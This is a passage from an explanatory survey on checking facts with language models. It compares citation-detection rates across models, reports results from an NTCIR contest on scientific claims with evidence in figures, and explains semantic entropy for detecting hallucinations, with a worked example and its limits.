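| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

All four models find nearly all the easy cases. On the hard ones, they differ in how readily they mark a citation, which matters when the cases to be found are rare, as they were in RTE-6 and RTE-7. If 50 of 1,000 citations were hard target cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about 41 of them and wrongly mark 113 other citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 would find 27 and wrongly mark 51. Most of the citations marked by either model would be false alarms that a lawyer would have to read.

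General models can also handle evidence that an ordinary NLI model cannot read, such as figures. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on scientific claims at the Japanese forum NTCIR, where some of the evidence is in figures. Older or smaller models did much worse on figures than on other evidence, but for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 the gap was only about 2 points.

The contest scored answers in pairs. Combining the three strongest models gave a pair accuracy of 72.2%, and adding weaker ones lowered it to 66.2%. Using a prior on which answers occur together in a pair raised pair accuracy to 93.5%. Someone checking a single claim has no matching pair to rely on, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well such a system would work in practice.

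### Semantic entropy

A checker needs a source, but people often ask language models questions without supplying one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times and used entailment to test whether its answers meant the same thing. The answers are likely to differ in meaning if the model is making them up, and otherwise should differ only in wording.

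To sort the replies by meaning, the method tests whether each entails the other, given the question. Replies that do so go into one group. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

summed over all the groups. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of replies in the group.

Suppose that a model answers "Who painted 'The Scream'?" ten times, each time in different words. Eight replies name Edvard Munch, one names Van Gogh and one names Klimt. An entropy based on wording would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten replies, because no two are worded the same way. The semantic entropy is only 0.92 bits, because eight of the replies mean the same thing. If the replies had instead fallen into groups of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 by meaning, the semantic entropy would be 2.17 bits, and a user would have good reason to distrust them.

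Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. The average was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy based on wording, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for flagging wrong answers, but in about a fifth of such comparisons it is higher for the right answer.

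The method fails most seriously on errors that a model repeats. A model that has learned a false date will give it every time, and the entropy will be zero. The difficulties of entailment also affect the method. "In 1893" entails "in the 1890s", but not the reverse, so two compatible replies end up in different groups and the model looks less certain than it is. Entailment as ordinary readers judge it is also not always transitive, so a reply may match one member of a group but not another. Because the program compares each new reply with only one member of each group, the result can then depend on the order of the replies.
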